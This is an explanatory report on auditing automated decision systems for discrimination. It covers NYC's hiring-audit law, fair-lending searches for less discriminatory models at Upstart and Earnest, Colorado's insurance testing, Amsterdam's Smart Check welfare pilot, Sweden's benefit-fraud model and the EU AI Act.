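In December 2025, New York State Comptroller Thomas DiNapoli published a review of DCWP's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. His staff checked 32 companies and found 17 potential violations, while DCWP had found one, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). DLA Piper reports that the review also criticized how the department handled complaints and checked compliance.

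DiNapoli's announcement, which the local blog 100 Percent Bronx (2025) republished, explains that DCWP had trouble identifying violations when employers did not disclose their use of AI or post an audit. Applicants had the same problem, and someone who doesn't know a tool rejected them is unlikely to complain. An agency that relies on complaints and public postings will therefore mostly find employers that have at least tried to comply.

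DCWP agreed to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. The department also has a new commissioner in 2026, Sam Levine, who previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, and Mayor Zohran Mamdani has expanded its budget and staff. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) lists algorithmic decisions among Levine's early priorities and advises companies to inventory their automated hiring tools. The department's new research and analytics division could help it look for tools that employers haven't disclosed.

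Stricter enforcement would produce more audits, but not more informative ones. To get those, DCWP would have to change its rules and require results for each position, or impact ratios at the top of a ranking. The proposed rules that WilmerHale describes concern fees and chatbots instead.

### What happens if the federal categories disappear

DCWP wrote its formulas into the city's rules, so they will remain in force even if the EEOC rescinds the Uniform Guidelines. The sex and race categories are less secure because the rules define them as those employers must report on the EEO-1, the federal form that counts a company's workers by job, race and sex, and cite the federal regulation that requires that reporting.

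The July 2026 proposal by the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission to abolish the form would also remove that requirement from federal regulations. The city's definition would then refer to a duty that no longer exists, and a literal reading would leave auditors no categories to compare. A court would more likely read the rules as keeping the list in force when the city adopted them, because the literal reading would make the audit pointless. The city could remove the doubt by listing the categories in its own law and rules. Until then, auditors are safest if they keep using the existing two sex categories and seven race and ethnicity categories.

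Abolishing the form could also leave gaps in the audits' data. Some employers might stop asking applicants about race and sex once they no longer needed the same information about their workers, and the number of applicants in the "unknown" category would grow. The rules require employers to publish that number but set no limit on it, so an employer could comply with an audit that left out most of its applicants. If people who decline to answer have different selection rates from those who answer, the published ratios will be misleading.

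In support of its proposal, the EEOC argues that the form makes employers classify workers by race without any allegation of discrimination, and that this may violate the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection. An employer could challenge the city's mandatory audit by race on the same ground. The city could reply that its law is narrower, because it covers only employers that use certain tools and examines a particular selection practice. But the audit requirement also applies whether or not anyone has alleged discrimination.

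## Lending and insurance: the search for a less discriminatory model

New York's auditors leave out applicants whose race they don't know. Reviewers of consumer loans can't do that, because outside mortgage lending a creditor usually has no record of anyone's race. They estimate race instead and compare approval rates across the estimated groups. They then look for another model that predicts repayment about as well with a smaller gap in approval rates, a search New York's law doesn't require. In a disparate impact claim, this search supplies the evidence for the third step, showing that a less discriminatory alternative exists.

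### Measuring a gap without race records

The usual method is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which uses a person's surname and address to estimate the probability that they belong to each racial or ethnic group. The law firm Relman Colfax explains in *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2021) how it applied BISG to Upstart, an online lender. An applicant with a 50% chance of being Black and a 50% chance of being white counts as half a person in each group. The firm did not test results for Native American or multiracial applicants because BISG is too unreliable for them.

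Estimating race from surnames and addresses can understate a gap in approval rates. Suppose a lender approves 60% of white applicants and 40% of Black applicants wherever they live. It has 1,000 applicants from a neighborhood that is 80% white and 20% Black, and 1,000 from one with the reverse mix, and surnames add no information about race. The lender approves 56% of applicants in the first neighborhood and 44% in the second. Weighting those rates by each neighborhood's racial makeup gives estimated approval rates of 53.6% for white applicants and 46.4% for Black applicants. The estimated impact ratio is therefore 0.87, while the true ratio is 0.67.

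If the lender instead approved 60% of everyone in the first neighborhood and 40% of everyone in the second, the estimate would be exactly right. BISG therefore estimates approval gaps well when they follow neighborhoods and surnames, but poorly when they are between neighbors of different races.

Lending reviewers use two measures. For approvals they use the impact ratio, though they divide by the rate of a fixed comparison group, such as white applicants, so the ratio can exceed 1. For interest rates and risk scores they use the standardized mean difference:

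(group's average − comparison group's average) ÷ standard deviation across all applicants

If Black borrowers pay 18% on average, white borrowers pay 16.5%, and the standard deviation is 5 points, the result is 0.30.

Relman Colfax searched for alternatives when a gap was statistically significant and either the impact ratio was below 0.90 or the standardized mean difference was above 0.30. Many lenders use these thresholds internally. The firm argued that 0.90 suits credit better than the four-fifths rule because it is far easier to change an automated credit model and measure the effect than to do the same with most hiring tests.

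It did not control for credit history or other lending criteria at this stage. Even a legitimate criterion can have a substitute that works as well with less disparate impact, and controlling for the criterion would hide the gap that prompts people to look for one.

### How the search works

A search has four steps:

1. Train many versions of the model, with different combinations of variables and different settings. None of them uses race as an input.
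2. Measure each version's accuracy and group gaps on data that did not train it.
3. Discard versions that predict meaningfully worse or create a large new gap for another group.
4. Choose the version with the smallest gap from those that remain.

A hypothetical lender has 1,000 applicants from each of two groups and enough money for 1,200 loans. Any sensible model approves the same 1,000 people, 550 from Group A and 450 from Group B, and refuses the same 600. The remaining 400, half from each group, are borderline, and the models differ in which 200 they approve.

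| Model | Approved, A | Approved, B | Impact ratio | Defaults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 700 | 500 | 0.71 | 80 |
| Candidate 1 | 650 | 550 | 0.85 | 80 |
| Candidate 2 | 630 | 570 | 0.90 | 84 |
| Candidate 3 | 600 | 600 | 1.00 | 108 |

The current model ranks borderline applicants by how long they have held their job, while Candidate 1 ranks them by how regularly they have paid rent. The two variables predict default equally well. But fewer borderline applicants in Group B have held a job for long, so the current model approves fewer of them.

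Candidate 1 narrows the gap without adding any defaults. This is possible because accuracy depends only on the total number of mistakes, and two models can make the same number of mistakes about different people. Researchers call this model multiplicity, and it is common in models with many overlapping variables because one variable can often replace another. A developer who trained only for accuracy would have had no reason to prefer Candidate 1 to the current model.

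A lender that accepts no extra defaults would choose Candidate 1, while one that treats 84 defaults as equivalent to 80 would choose Candidate 2. Candidate 3 reaches demographic parity but adds 28 defaults, which few lenders would accept. So the result of the search depends on how much accuracy the lender has to give up.

### The Upstart monitorship

Upstart runs a platform through which banks make personal loans. Its model predicts default and early repayment, partly from applicants' education. A pricing engine converts the predictions into an interest rate, and Upstart turns down anyone whose rate would exceed its partner banks' maximum.

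In February 2020 an advocacy group, the Student Borrower Protection Center, reported that lenders using education data charged otherwise similar applicants more if they had attended minority-serving colleges. Upstart, one of the lenders, disputed this, but in December it agreed with the center and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund to let Relman Colfax test its model. Under the agreement, Relman Colfax had to look for less discriminatory alternatives that "maintain" the model's predictiveness (NAACP Legal Defense Fund, 2020). The parties later disagreed over what "maintain" required.

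The firm found impact ratios below 0.90 for Black applicants in early 2021 and again in early 2022. No other group it tested had a ratio that low, and no gap in interest rates reached 0.30. Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2022) then describes the search, which came down to two candidates:

| Compared with Upstart's current model | Model 2 | Model 4 |
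|---|---|---|
| Rise in prediction error | 4.8 points | 15.3 points |
| Impact ratios | Higher for Black and Hispanic applicants | At least 0.90 for every group |
| Loan offers that applicants accept | Up 3.7% | Up 10.5% |
| Expected profit for banks and investors | Down 3.6% | Down 12.2% |

The points are units of Upstart's own error measure, a confidential formula that combines default and early repayment. The profit estimates assume that the current model predicts every borrower's behavior correctly, but it overpredicted default, and nobody knows how the applicants it refused would have repaid. When Relman Colfax looked only at how well the models identified defaulters, Model 2 did as well as the current one.

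The firm would probably have recommended Model 2, but Upstart updated its model before the analysis was complete. The firm therefore recommended that Upstart run the same search on later versions.

The firm had said it would reject an alternative model that predicted risk meaningfully less accurately for some protected groups, but the firm never checked Model 2 for this, according to Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2024). If an auditor omits that check, a search that improves approval ratios could damage calibration without the auditor noticing.

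### How much accuracy a lender must give up

Relman Colfax set its tolerance by estimating how much the current model's average error varies by chance. The standard error was 10 points, and the firm treated any alternative within that range as good enough. It reasoned that Upstart had already accepted this much uncertainty when it began using the model. Model 2 was within the range and Model 4 was outside it.

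Upstart instead compares two models on the same test data and looks at the difference. An invented example with five test sets shows how the two methods can disagree:

| Test set | Current model's error | Alternative's error | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 480 | 484 | +4 |
| 2 | 500 | 506 | +6 |
| 3 | 520 | 525 | +5 |
| 4 | 490 | 493 | +3 |
| 5 | 510 | 517 | +7 |
| Average | 500 | 505 | +5 |

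The current model's average has a standard error of about 7 points, so the alternative is within Relman Colfax's range. But the average difference between the two models has a standard error of only 0.7 points, so Upstart would conclude that the alternative is definitely worse and reject it.

Upstart's method is the better way to find out which model is more accurate, because it tests both models on the same easy and hard cases. But even when a lender can be certain that a difference exists, the method doesn't show whether it is large enough to affect the lender's business.

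Relman Colfax's range has a different weakness because it depends on the amount of testing. With 15 test sets instead of five, the firm calculated a range of about 5 points, though it thought this was probably too narrow. Model 2 would still have passed, but barely. With enough data, the range would exclude almost any loss of accuracy, even though the lender's needs hadn't changed.

A lender's own conduct is probably a better guide to how much lost accuracy matters. Upstart typically doesn't replace a model for a gain of less than one point, so it could hardly argue that a loss that small is serious. Some other lenders rule out an alternative if a standard accuracy measure falls by more than 5%, and some of them use the same threshold to decide when to rebuild a model.

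Relman Colfax also tested whether a measured loss would last. An alternative that was 8.9 points worse on loans from the training period was only 0.4 points worse on loans from early 2019, and did better in two of five subsets. This evidence is suggestive but fairly weak, because the firm used data from the later loans to decide which variables to remove. If the estimated 3.6% fall in profit under Model 2 were accurate, banks and investors could reasonably object to it.

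Upstart and Relman Colfax never agreed. In a joint statement on Upstart's website, Upstart maintained that the proposed approach would reduce accuracy unacceptably. Relman Colfax replied that a lender that insists on equal accuracy will rarely adopt any alternative, because its developers optimized the current model for accuracy. No court has settled the question for a model like Upstart's. Under the Office of Legal Counsel's reading of Title VII, a "reasonably debatable" loss defeats an alternative. That reading would favor Upstart if courts applied it to lending.

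Upstart adopted most of the other recommendations, including the 0.90 trigger. It also developed a newer search method but, citing operating costs, planned to use it only when the impact ratio is below 0.80, or when the ratio is below 0.90 and the model overpredicts default for a protected group. In other cases between 0.80 and 0.90, it uses a more traditional search. The check for overprediction is a form of calibration test, but Upstart still has to search when a model passes it and the impact ratio is below 0.90.

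### Proving that an alternative exists

Failing to find a less discriminatory model doesn't prove that none exists. *Operationalizing the Search for Less Discriminatory Alternatives in Fair Lending* (Gillis, Meursault and Ustun, 2024) presents a method for linear models that either finds a less discriminatory alternative or certifies that there is none. A certificate would help a lender show that it could not have done better, but it covers only linear models and the measures of accuracy and disparity that the auditor chose.

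A search can also find a worthless alternative. Once a lender knows which borrowers repaid, anyone can write a rule that fits those borrowers perfectly but fails on the next applicant. In *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas argue that comparisons without fresh test data face this kind of problem, and that no purely numerical definition is enough. They think the law also needs a standard of reasonableness.

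Plaintiffs have a harder problem, because they must prove that an alternative exists and seldom have the model, the data or the computing power. *Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints* (Cen, Karthik and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to test for an alternative without building it. The plaintiff trains as few as seven small models and plots each one's prediction loss against its demographic parity gap. A formula then extrapolates from these points to a curve showing the best combinations of loss and gap that a model as large as the defendant's could achieve. If the defendant's model is well short of that curve, a less discriminatory alternative probably exists.

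The defendant would still have to supply a small sample of its training data and estimate the size of its model and its full training set. The plaintiff also needs test data, which both sides should already have from earlier steps in the case. Cen and colleagues found that the formula held on synthetic data even when some of its assumptions failed, but a court would probably want to see it work on real loans or job applications before relying on it. The court would also have to accept demographic parity as the measure of discrimination.

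### What Massachusetts ordered Earnest to test

Upstart agreed to let outsiders search for a less discriminatory model. Massachusetts took action against the student loan lender Earnest Operations, alleging that it had not tested its models for disparate impact. The Massachusetts Attorney General's Office announced a settlement on July 10, 2025 (*AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender*, 2025). Earnest denies the allegations.

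Until September 2017, Earnest's model for refinancing student loans used the Cohort Default Rate, the average default rate among borrowers from the applicant's college. The state alleged that this penalized Black and Hispanic applicants more often than white ones. Using the rate resembles redlining because an applicant's result depends partly on whether other borrowers from the same college repaid their loans.

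The state also alleged that Earnest designed its model for new student loans, at least in part, to replicate earlier refinancing decisions. If so, the target label was a past decision rather than repayment. A test against that label would measure how well the model copied those decisions, including any bias in them.

The Massachusetts Attorney General's Office's *Assurance of Discontinuance*, which contains the settlement's terms, requires Earnest to:

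- test its lending models and automatic refusal rules every year, and again after trigger events such as a model update
- keep an inventory of its models and their test results
- stop using the Cohort Default Rate and school rank as inputs
- report to the Attorney General, at first after an internal review and then every year for three years

It doesn't specify a fairness metric or threshold, or require a search for less discriminatory models. Earnest must keep each applicant's data, the model's prediction, the decision, the price and any repayment history. With estimates of race, an auditor could use these records to calculate approval ratios and price gaps for all applicants, and calibration for borrowers. Earnest could therefore choose among several criteria.

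The ban on two inputs is much easier to enforce, but it may achieve less because other variables can carry similar information. The settlement does not stop Earnest from grouping colleges by their graduates' income, as Upstart does.

### Regulation B without the effects test

Massachusetts relied partly on the federal Equal Credit Opportunity Act. Regulation B, which implements the Act, had stated since 1977 that Congress intended an "effects test", meaning disparate impact, to apply to credit. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) removed the test in a rule that took effect on July 21, 2026. The regulation now says the Act does not provide for it.

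Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) notes that lenders still may not discriminate intentionally, including by deliberately using a neutral factor as a proxy for race or sex. The comment on proxies covers factors meant to advantage a group as well as those meant to disadvantage one. A lender that drops a variable only to raise Black applicants' approval rate might therefore face a complaint of intentional discrimination, as under the strict reading of *Ricci*.

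The National Fair Housing Alliance has asked a federal court in Washington to vacate the rule, and Relman Colfax is among the firms representing it. The National Consumer Law Center's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* (2026) describes the case as pending and notes that the plaintiff did not request temporary relief. The center, which opposes the rule, argues that the Act uses the same phrase, "on the basis of", that the Supreme Court interpreted in *Griggs*. Judges no longer have to defer to the CFPB's reading of the Act, but a borrower who brings a disparate impact claim under it must first persuade a judge to reject that reading.

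Two other kinds of law still support such claims:

- **The Fair Housing Act** covers mortgages, home equity loans and loans for home improvements. The Department of Housing and Urban Development proposed in January 2026 to repeal its disparate impact regulation, but *Inclusive Communities* allows these claims under the Act itself.
- **State law** can cover car loans, credit cards and personal loans. NCLC identifies California, Illinois, Massachusetts, New Jersey and New York as having strong statutes.

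A national lender therefore still has reasons to search for alternatives, although federal enforcement is much less likely. The rule may even force Earnest to retest its models, because Earnest's settlement lists "changes in regulatory guidance" as a possible trigger event.

### Colorado's draft test for insurers

Colorado's insurance rules are separate from the general AI law that the state replaced in May 2026. They cover insurers that use external consumer data, such as credit scores, shopping habits or court records, and models built on such data. In September 2023 the state's insurance regulator drafted a test for life insurers, the Colorado Division of Insurance's *Concerning Quantitative Testing of External Consumer Data and Information Sources*. An insurer would:

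1. Estimate each applicant's race with a version of BISG that also uses first names.
2. Use regression to compare approval rates for Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants with those for white applicants. It may control for policy type, amount of coverage, age, gender and tobacco use.
3. Do the same for the premium per $1,000 of coverage.
4. Test individual variables if a gap is statistically significant and reaches five percentage points for approvals or 5% for premiums.

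Steps 2 and 3 test conditional demographic parity, with the five controls as the legitimate factors. Regression only approximates the strict definition, because it estimates an average gap rather than comparing each set of similar people separately.

Colorado's thresholds for insurers can conflict with those in lending because they use the percentage-point gap between approval rates rather than the impact ratio, which is the Black approval rate divided by the white rate. If an insurer approves 91% of white applicants and 85% of Black applicants, the six-point gap leads to further testing in Colorado, although the impact ratio is 0.93. If it approves 20% and 17%, the three-point gap passes, although the ratio is lower, at 0.85.

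The price threshold is also odd because it compares a group's premium with the average for all policies rather than with white customers' premium. Suppose half the customers are white and pay $1.00, and half are Hispanic and pay $1.08. The average is $1.04, so Hispanic customers pay only 3.8% more than average, which doesn't trigger further testing.

### Which controls are legitimate

Age and tobacco use are easy to defend because they directly affect the risk of death. Policy type describes what the customer is buying. Coverage amount is more doubtful because it may partly reflect wealth, so controlling for it could hide a wealth-related gap.

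A credit score would be a bad control because it is part of what the audit is testing. Suppose an insurer approves 95% of applicants with good credit and 75% of those with poor credit, whatever their race:

| | White applicants | Black applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Good credit | 760 of 800 | 475 of 500 |
| Poor credit | 150 of 200 | 375 of 500 |
| All | 910 of 1,000 = 91% | 850 of 1,000 = 85% |

If the auditor controls for credit, the six-point gap disappears, and so does any reason to ask whether the insurer needs credit scores.

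The draft also excludes medical history from the first comparison, although life insurers have good reason to use it. A gap that reflects differences in health would therefore lead to further testing. That is acceptable for a screening test, as long as the next stage can distinguish a gap caused by real differences in risk from one caused by an unnecessary variable.

The draft's next stage can't reliably do that. The insurer would run one regression with all its variables and another that adds race. If the coefficient on any external variable changed, the insurer would have to treat that variable as unfairly discriminatory and correct the problem.

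Suppose an insurer charges everyone $1.00 per $1,000 of coverage, plus $0.20 for poor credit. The first regression reproduces this formula exactly, so adding race doesn't improve the fit and the credit coefficient stays at $0.20. Credit passes the test even though it created the whole gap in premiums. With a more complicated formula, a simple regression would fit less well, and adding race could shift the coefficients slightly for purely statistical reasons. The draft sets no minimum size for the shift, so harmless variables could fail the test.

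Both regressions examine the insurer's decisions rather than deaths. To find out whether credit history predicts mortality equally well for each group, an auditor would need a calibration test that uses death records. Finding out whether the insurer needs credit history at all would take a search like the one at Upstart.

Colorado has not put the draft into force. The Colorado Division of Insurance's *Notice of Adoption* covers a different regulation, on governance and risk management, which the Division extended from life insurers to car and health insurers in October 2025. Faegre Drinker (2025) explains that these insurers must determine whether their use of external data leads to unfair discrimination by race, and must correct any such discrimination that quantitative testing detects.

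ResourcePro's *Colorado Amended Bulletin B-10.004* (2026) reports that the division still had no testing standards on June 10, 2026, when it reissued guidance that lets insurers leave testing out of their annual reports until it adopts them. Until then, a Colorado insurer must correct any discrimination its tests find, but it can choose the test.

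## Amsterdam's welfare-fraud model: choosing a criterion and testing it in a pilot

Amsterdam, like Colorado's insurers, could choose its own fairness test when it built Smart Check, a model for deciding which welfare applications to investigate. The city chose a criterion, adjusted the model until different groups' results on it nearly matched, and then piloted the model on live applications, where disparities appeared in the opposite direction from the original ones. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives the technical results of an investigation that the nonprofit newsroom published in June 2025 with MIT Technology Review and a Dutch newspaper.

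The city gave the journalists its code and several versions of the model. Data protection law barred it from sharing applicants' records, so city staff ran the journalists' tests and returned the totals. The journalists could not fully reproduce some of the city's earlier results, so small differences in the figures may not be reliable.

### What Smart Check predicted

A caseworker checks each welfare application in Amsterdam and sends doubtful ones to an investigator, who can demand bank statements, summon the applicant or visit their home. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong, according to a city official cited in Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). The city wanted its model, Smart Check, to take over the caseworker's first check, flag fewer people and find more real errors. According to Trouw's *Amsterdam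 Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025), the aim was to keep people out of debt, because anyone who receives too much must repay the excess.

The model used 15 factors, such as an applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of registered addresses. It left out gender, nationality and age. The city trained it on about 3,400 past investigations and flagged anyone who scored above 0.56.

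The target label was whether an application had been "investigation-worthy", which the city admitted was partly subjective. The training data were also unrepresentative, because more than half of the cases were investigation-worthy, while caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people in practice.

### Who bears the wrongful investigations

The City of Amsterdam's *The Fairness Handbook* (2022) advises developers to work out first whom a system might harm and how, and then to choose a metric. For Smart Check, the harm was an investigation without good cause. The city decided to equalise the false positive share, which is the number of people wrongly flagged divided by everyone in the group:

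False positive share = FPR × (1 − p)

These are the original model's results for Dutch and non-Dutch applicants. The base rates follow from the other figures.

| | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| False positive share | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| False positive rate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, among those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| Base rate (investigation-worthy) | 47% | 60% |

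Non-Dutch applicants do worse on the first three measures, but Dutch applicants do worse on the fourth, which tests predictive parity. The city rejected predictive parity because it thought the criterion concerned the efficiency of the model's predictions rather than their impact on vulnerable groups.

The false positive share is also easier to calculate. The city needs only the number of applicants and the results of its investigations, whereas the false positive rate also requires knowing how many of the applicants it did not investigate had made no error.

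However, the city's criterion equalizes the share of all applicants in each group who are wrongly investigated, which can leave honest applicants in one group at greater risk than those in another. At the base rates in the table, a false positive share of 13.7% in both groups would mean a false positive rate of 26% for Dutch applicants and 34% for non-Dutch applicants. Honest non-Dutch applicants would face the greater risk because they make up a smaller share of their group. Equal false positive rates would better fit the city's concern about needless investigations.

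Equal investigation rates wouldn't protect honest people either. Suppose the city investigates 100 of 1,000 applicants in each of two groups. In Group A, 60 of the 100 have made errors, but in Group B only 20 have. The impact ratio is a perfect 1.00, yet the city wrongly investigates 80 people in Group B, compared with 40 in Group A. This could happen because the model's information about Group B is worse, or because the city flagged extra people from Group B to make the rates match.

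Because being flagged is a burden, an auditor also has to read the impact ratio in reverse. Smart Check flagged Dutch applicants at 0.65 times the rate of non-Dutch applicants. Under a mechanical four-fifths test, that ratio would count as adverse impact against the Dutch, even though they were flagged less often.

False negatives matter less to welfare applicants than to job applicants, but they can still do harm. A person whose honest mistake goes unnoticed may later owe the city months of benefits. Amsterdam wanted to prevent such debts, so it had a reason to compare false negatives across groups as well, which its criterion does not measure.

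### The first model and the reweighting

In May 2022 the city ran the first model on a year of recent applications. Experts then re-examined the applications it had flagged, without consequences for the applicants. People without Dutch nationality were 30% more likely than Dutch nationals to be wrongly flagged, people with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely as those with a Western one, and men were 14% more likely than women.

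The city ran the same test on its caseworkers, which few organisations do before automating a decision. The caseworkers' errors fell more heavily on women and Dutch nationals, the opposite of the model's pattern.

To repair the model, the city changed how much each past case counted in training. It gave more weight to Western applicants who had needed investigation and to non-Western applicants who had not, and less weight to the rest. In an invented example with 1,000 past cases from each group:

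| Past cases | Number | Weight | Weighted number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western, investigation-worthy | 400 | 1.25 | 500 |
| Western, not worthy | 600 | 0.83 | 500 |
| Non-Western, investigation-worthy | 600 | 0.83 | 500 |
| Non-Western, not worthy | 400 | 1.25 | 500 |

The model then learns from data in which both groups need investigation equally often. It uses nationality in training but not when it scores an applicant. The weights correct the data if prejudiced caseworkers produced the original gap, but make it less accurate if the gap was real. They don't directly equalise the false positive share, so the city had to measure it again afterwards.

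The shares for Western and non-Western applicants were now almost the same, and internal tests suggested the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. But the gap in predictive parity between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants grew substantially. The model also became less fair to full-time parents, whom it had already wrongly flagged more often than other people. The city had not noticed this because its bias analysis didn't cover applicants with children. Lighthouse Reports tested for bias by parenthood, gender, nationality and three age cut-offs.

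When base rates differ, the gaps can't all close completely, but narrowing one doesn't always widen another. Lighthouse Reports therefore overstates the trade-off between criteria by calling it mathematically guaranteed. In the hiring example, selecting 200 high scorers from each group narrowed the gaps in both selection rates and false positive rates without breaking predictive parity.

### What the pilot found

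In the spring and summer of 2023, the city ran nearly 1,600 new applications through the reweighted model, and this time a flag could lead to an investigation. The table shows which group was more likely to be wrongly flagged at each stage.

| | Caseworkers | First model | Reweighted model, old applications | Reweighted model, pilot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nationality | Dutch | Non-Dutch, by 30% | About equal | Dutch |
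| Sex | Women | Men, by 14% | Men | Women, by 22% |
| Children | Not tested | Parents | Parents, by more | Parents |

The model also flagged more people than caseworkers had, and was no better at finding applications that needed investigation. Lighthouse Reports thinks the cut-off was too low, which is plausible for a model trained on data where most cases were worth investigating. A higher cut-off could have reduced the number of flags, but the low cut-off doesn't explain why the disparities reversed.

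A change in base rates can create a new disparity even if the model's error rates stay the same. Suppose a city has equalised the false positive share on its test data, and both groups then turn out to make fewer errors in live applications:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| False positive rate, in testing and in use | 24% | 30% |
| Base rate in testing | 50% | 60% |
| False positive share in testing | 12% | 12% |
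| Base rate in use | 10% | 10% |
| False positive share in use | 21.6% | 27% |

If Group B stands for non-Dutch applicants, this gap is in the wrong direction to explain the results of Amsterdam's pilot. Something else must have changed there, perhaps the mix of applicants or how investigators judged them.

The city's account is more favourable. Its research platform, openresearch.amsterdam, reports that the model seemed to do better than the old method and produced fewer false positives, and that the bias analysis was inconclusive. The journalists' account of the model's accuracy is more convincing, because they had the pilot's confusion matrices. Both accounts of bias could be right. If half of the 1,600 applicants were women, and the model wrongly flagged 15% of men and 18.3% of women, it would wrongly flag women 22% more often, but the difference would be only 1.8 standard deviations,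 so chance could explain it. A pilot of this size can reveal a twofold disparity but often not a smaller one.

The project team wanted about 12 more months of testing, but Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, stopped the pilot in November 2023 because the city could not be certain of preventing unintended discrimination. No statistical test can provide that certainty. The city went back to relying on its caseworkers, who don't meet that standard either. It estimates it spent about €500,000 on Smart Check, plus €35,000 on a contract with the consultancy Deloitte.

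### The objection that no metric could answer

Amsterdam's Participation Council, a body of up to 15 benefit recipients and advocates, had opposed the project long before the pilot. In a March 2022 letter, it argued that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and should stop. It wrote that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, so processing everyone's personal data to find them was disproportionate. It also objected to the use of age as a risk factor and to the lack of democratic control.

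The city removed age and other variables that could introduce bias, took more care over personal data, and continued the project. Its project manager told the reporters that the council would never have accepted Smart Check and was too emotional about the benefits system. *Researchworthiness*, an entry in the Algorithm Register, where the city describes its algorithms to the public, defended the model as proportionate because better predictions would mean fewer needless investigations.

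That was a relevant reply to the complaint about proportionality, but it depended on the model working, and the pilot led to more investigations. It didn't address the Participation Council's other complaint, that nobody had democratically approved such profiling. City council members learned of the pilot only in the month it was due to begin. Equalising the false positive share could settle who bears the burden of wrongful investigations, but the Participation Council was asking whether the city should use a model to impose that burden at all.

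### Sweden's parental benefit model

Sweden's Social Insurance Agency, Försäkringskassan, used a machine-learning model to choose which parents to investigate among those claiming a benefit for staying home with a sick child. In 2018 the inspectorate that supervises the agency concluded that the model failed to treat people equally, but the agency rejected the finding. Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet later obtained the inspectorate's data, which covered 5,082 people the model selected in 2017 and 1,047 the agency picked at random.

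The random sample shows how often each group makes mistakes, so an auditor can estimate the error rates that most audits lack the data for. Lighthouse Reports' *How we tested outcome data against six different statistical fairness definitions* gives these approximate ratios between groups:

| | Chance of a flag | Chance of a flag for people without mistakes | Share of flags that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
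| Women ÷ men | 1.5 | 1.7 | 0.93 |
| Foreign ÷ Swedish background | 2.5 | 2.4 | 1.20 |
| No degree ÷ degree | 3.3 | 3 | 1.19 |
| Below ÷ above median income | 3.0 | 3 | 1.09 |

The model failed demographic parity, equal false positive rates and predictive parity for all four pairs. The gaps in predictive parity were much smaller, and for the last three pairs they were in the opposite direction, because flags on people with a foreign background, no degree or a low income were more often right. An agency that reported only predictive parity could have said that the model was, if anything, more reliable for these groups.

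In the random sample, women made no more mistakes than men, so the impossibility theorems did not make any of the gaps between the two groups unavoidable.

The model also failed a test called equal burden, which requires a group's share of the people flagged to match its share of the people who make mistakes. Unlike demographic parity, equal burden lets an agency investigate a group more often if more of its members make mistakes. All four disadvantaged groups made up a larger share of the people flagged than of the people who made mistakes.

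Försäkringskassan had designed a fairness procedure of its own, and the 2017 results would have passed it:

1. Compare a group's share of the random sample with its share of the people the model selected. The group fails if its share doubles, halves or changes by more than 30 percentage points.
2. For a group that fails, compare its share of the people selected with its share of the correct flags. It fails again if these differ by more than 10 points.
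3. If it fails both steps, the legal department decides whether the agency can use the model anyway.

Men made up 44% of the random sample, so the first step would allow the model to select about 3.5 women for every man. The second step gives small groups almost no protection. If a group made up 8% of the people selected and all of its selected members were innocent, its share of correct flags would be zero, but the eight-point difference between the two shares would still pass.

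The agency did not dispute the journalists' analysis. It replied that an investigation is not a disadvantage, because a human investigator makes the final decision. Lighthouse Reports' *Behind a veil of secrecy, the social security agency deploys discriminatory algorithms* (2024) notes that investigations delay payments, and describes parents left without money for basic needs. If the agency were right, false positives could not harm anyone, and the agency would have had little reason to design a fairness procedure.

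Sweden's data protection authority, IMY, opened an inspection of Försäkringskassan's model in June 2025. Försäkringskassan stopped using the model that summer, and IMY closed the case in November without deciding whether the model had been lawful (*Beslut efter tillsyn enligt dataskyddsförordningen*, 2025). In Computer Weekly's *Swedish welfare authority suspends ‘discriminatory’ AI model*, Försäkringskassan said it had stopped in order to check the model against the EU's AI Act. It said it had no plans to bring the model back because it now receives absence data from employers, which should let it identify incorrect claims fairly accurately. However, a 2026 Försäkringskassan report describes continuing work on risk-based profiles for choosing whom to check.

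## Regulators that leave the choice open, and the reasons they ask for

Försäkringskassan took its model out of use to check it against the EU's AI Act, but the Act does not specify which fairness criterion to use. Most rules on automated decisions also leave this open. They require an organization to look for bias and sometimes to explain how it did so. New York City is unusual in prescribing which number to calculate.

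### What the AI Act asks for

The AI Act took effect in stages from August 2024. Its heaviest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, which include tools for hiring, credit scoring and public benefits. Most of these duties fall on the provider, which develops the system, and fewer on the deployer, which uses it.

Under Article 10 of the amended EU AI Act, providers must examine their data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination and take "appropriate measures" to detect, prevent and mitigate them. Their data practices must also cover their assumptions about what the data are supposed to measure, including the target label. The maker of the hospital risk score would have had to acknowledge that it was treating cost as a measure of medical need.

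Article 15 requires providers to declare their systems' accuracy metrics in the instructions for use. If a system keeps learning after release, providers must also limit the risk that biased outputs feed back into it. This could happen if a fraud model learned from investigations that its own outputs had triggered.

Neither article names a fairness criterion. The Act comes closest to asking for a justified choice in *Annex IV*, which lists what a provider's technical file must contain. The list includes:

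- the metrics used to measure potentially discriminatory impacts
- the system's accuracy for the specific groups it is meant to be used on
- any trade-offs in the technical solutions adopted to meet the Act's requirements
- a description of why the performance metrics are appropriate for the system
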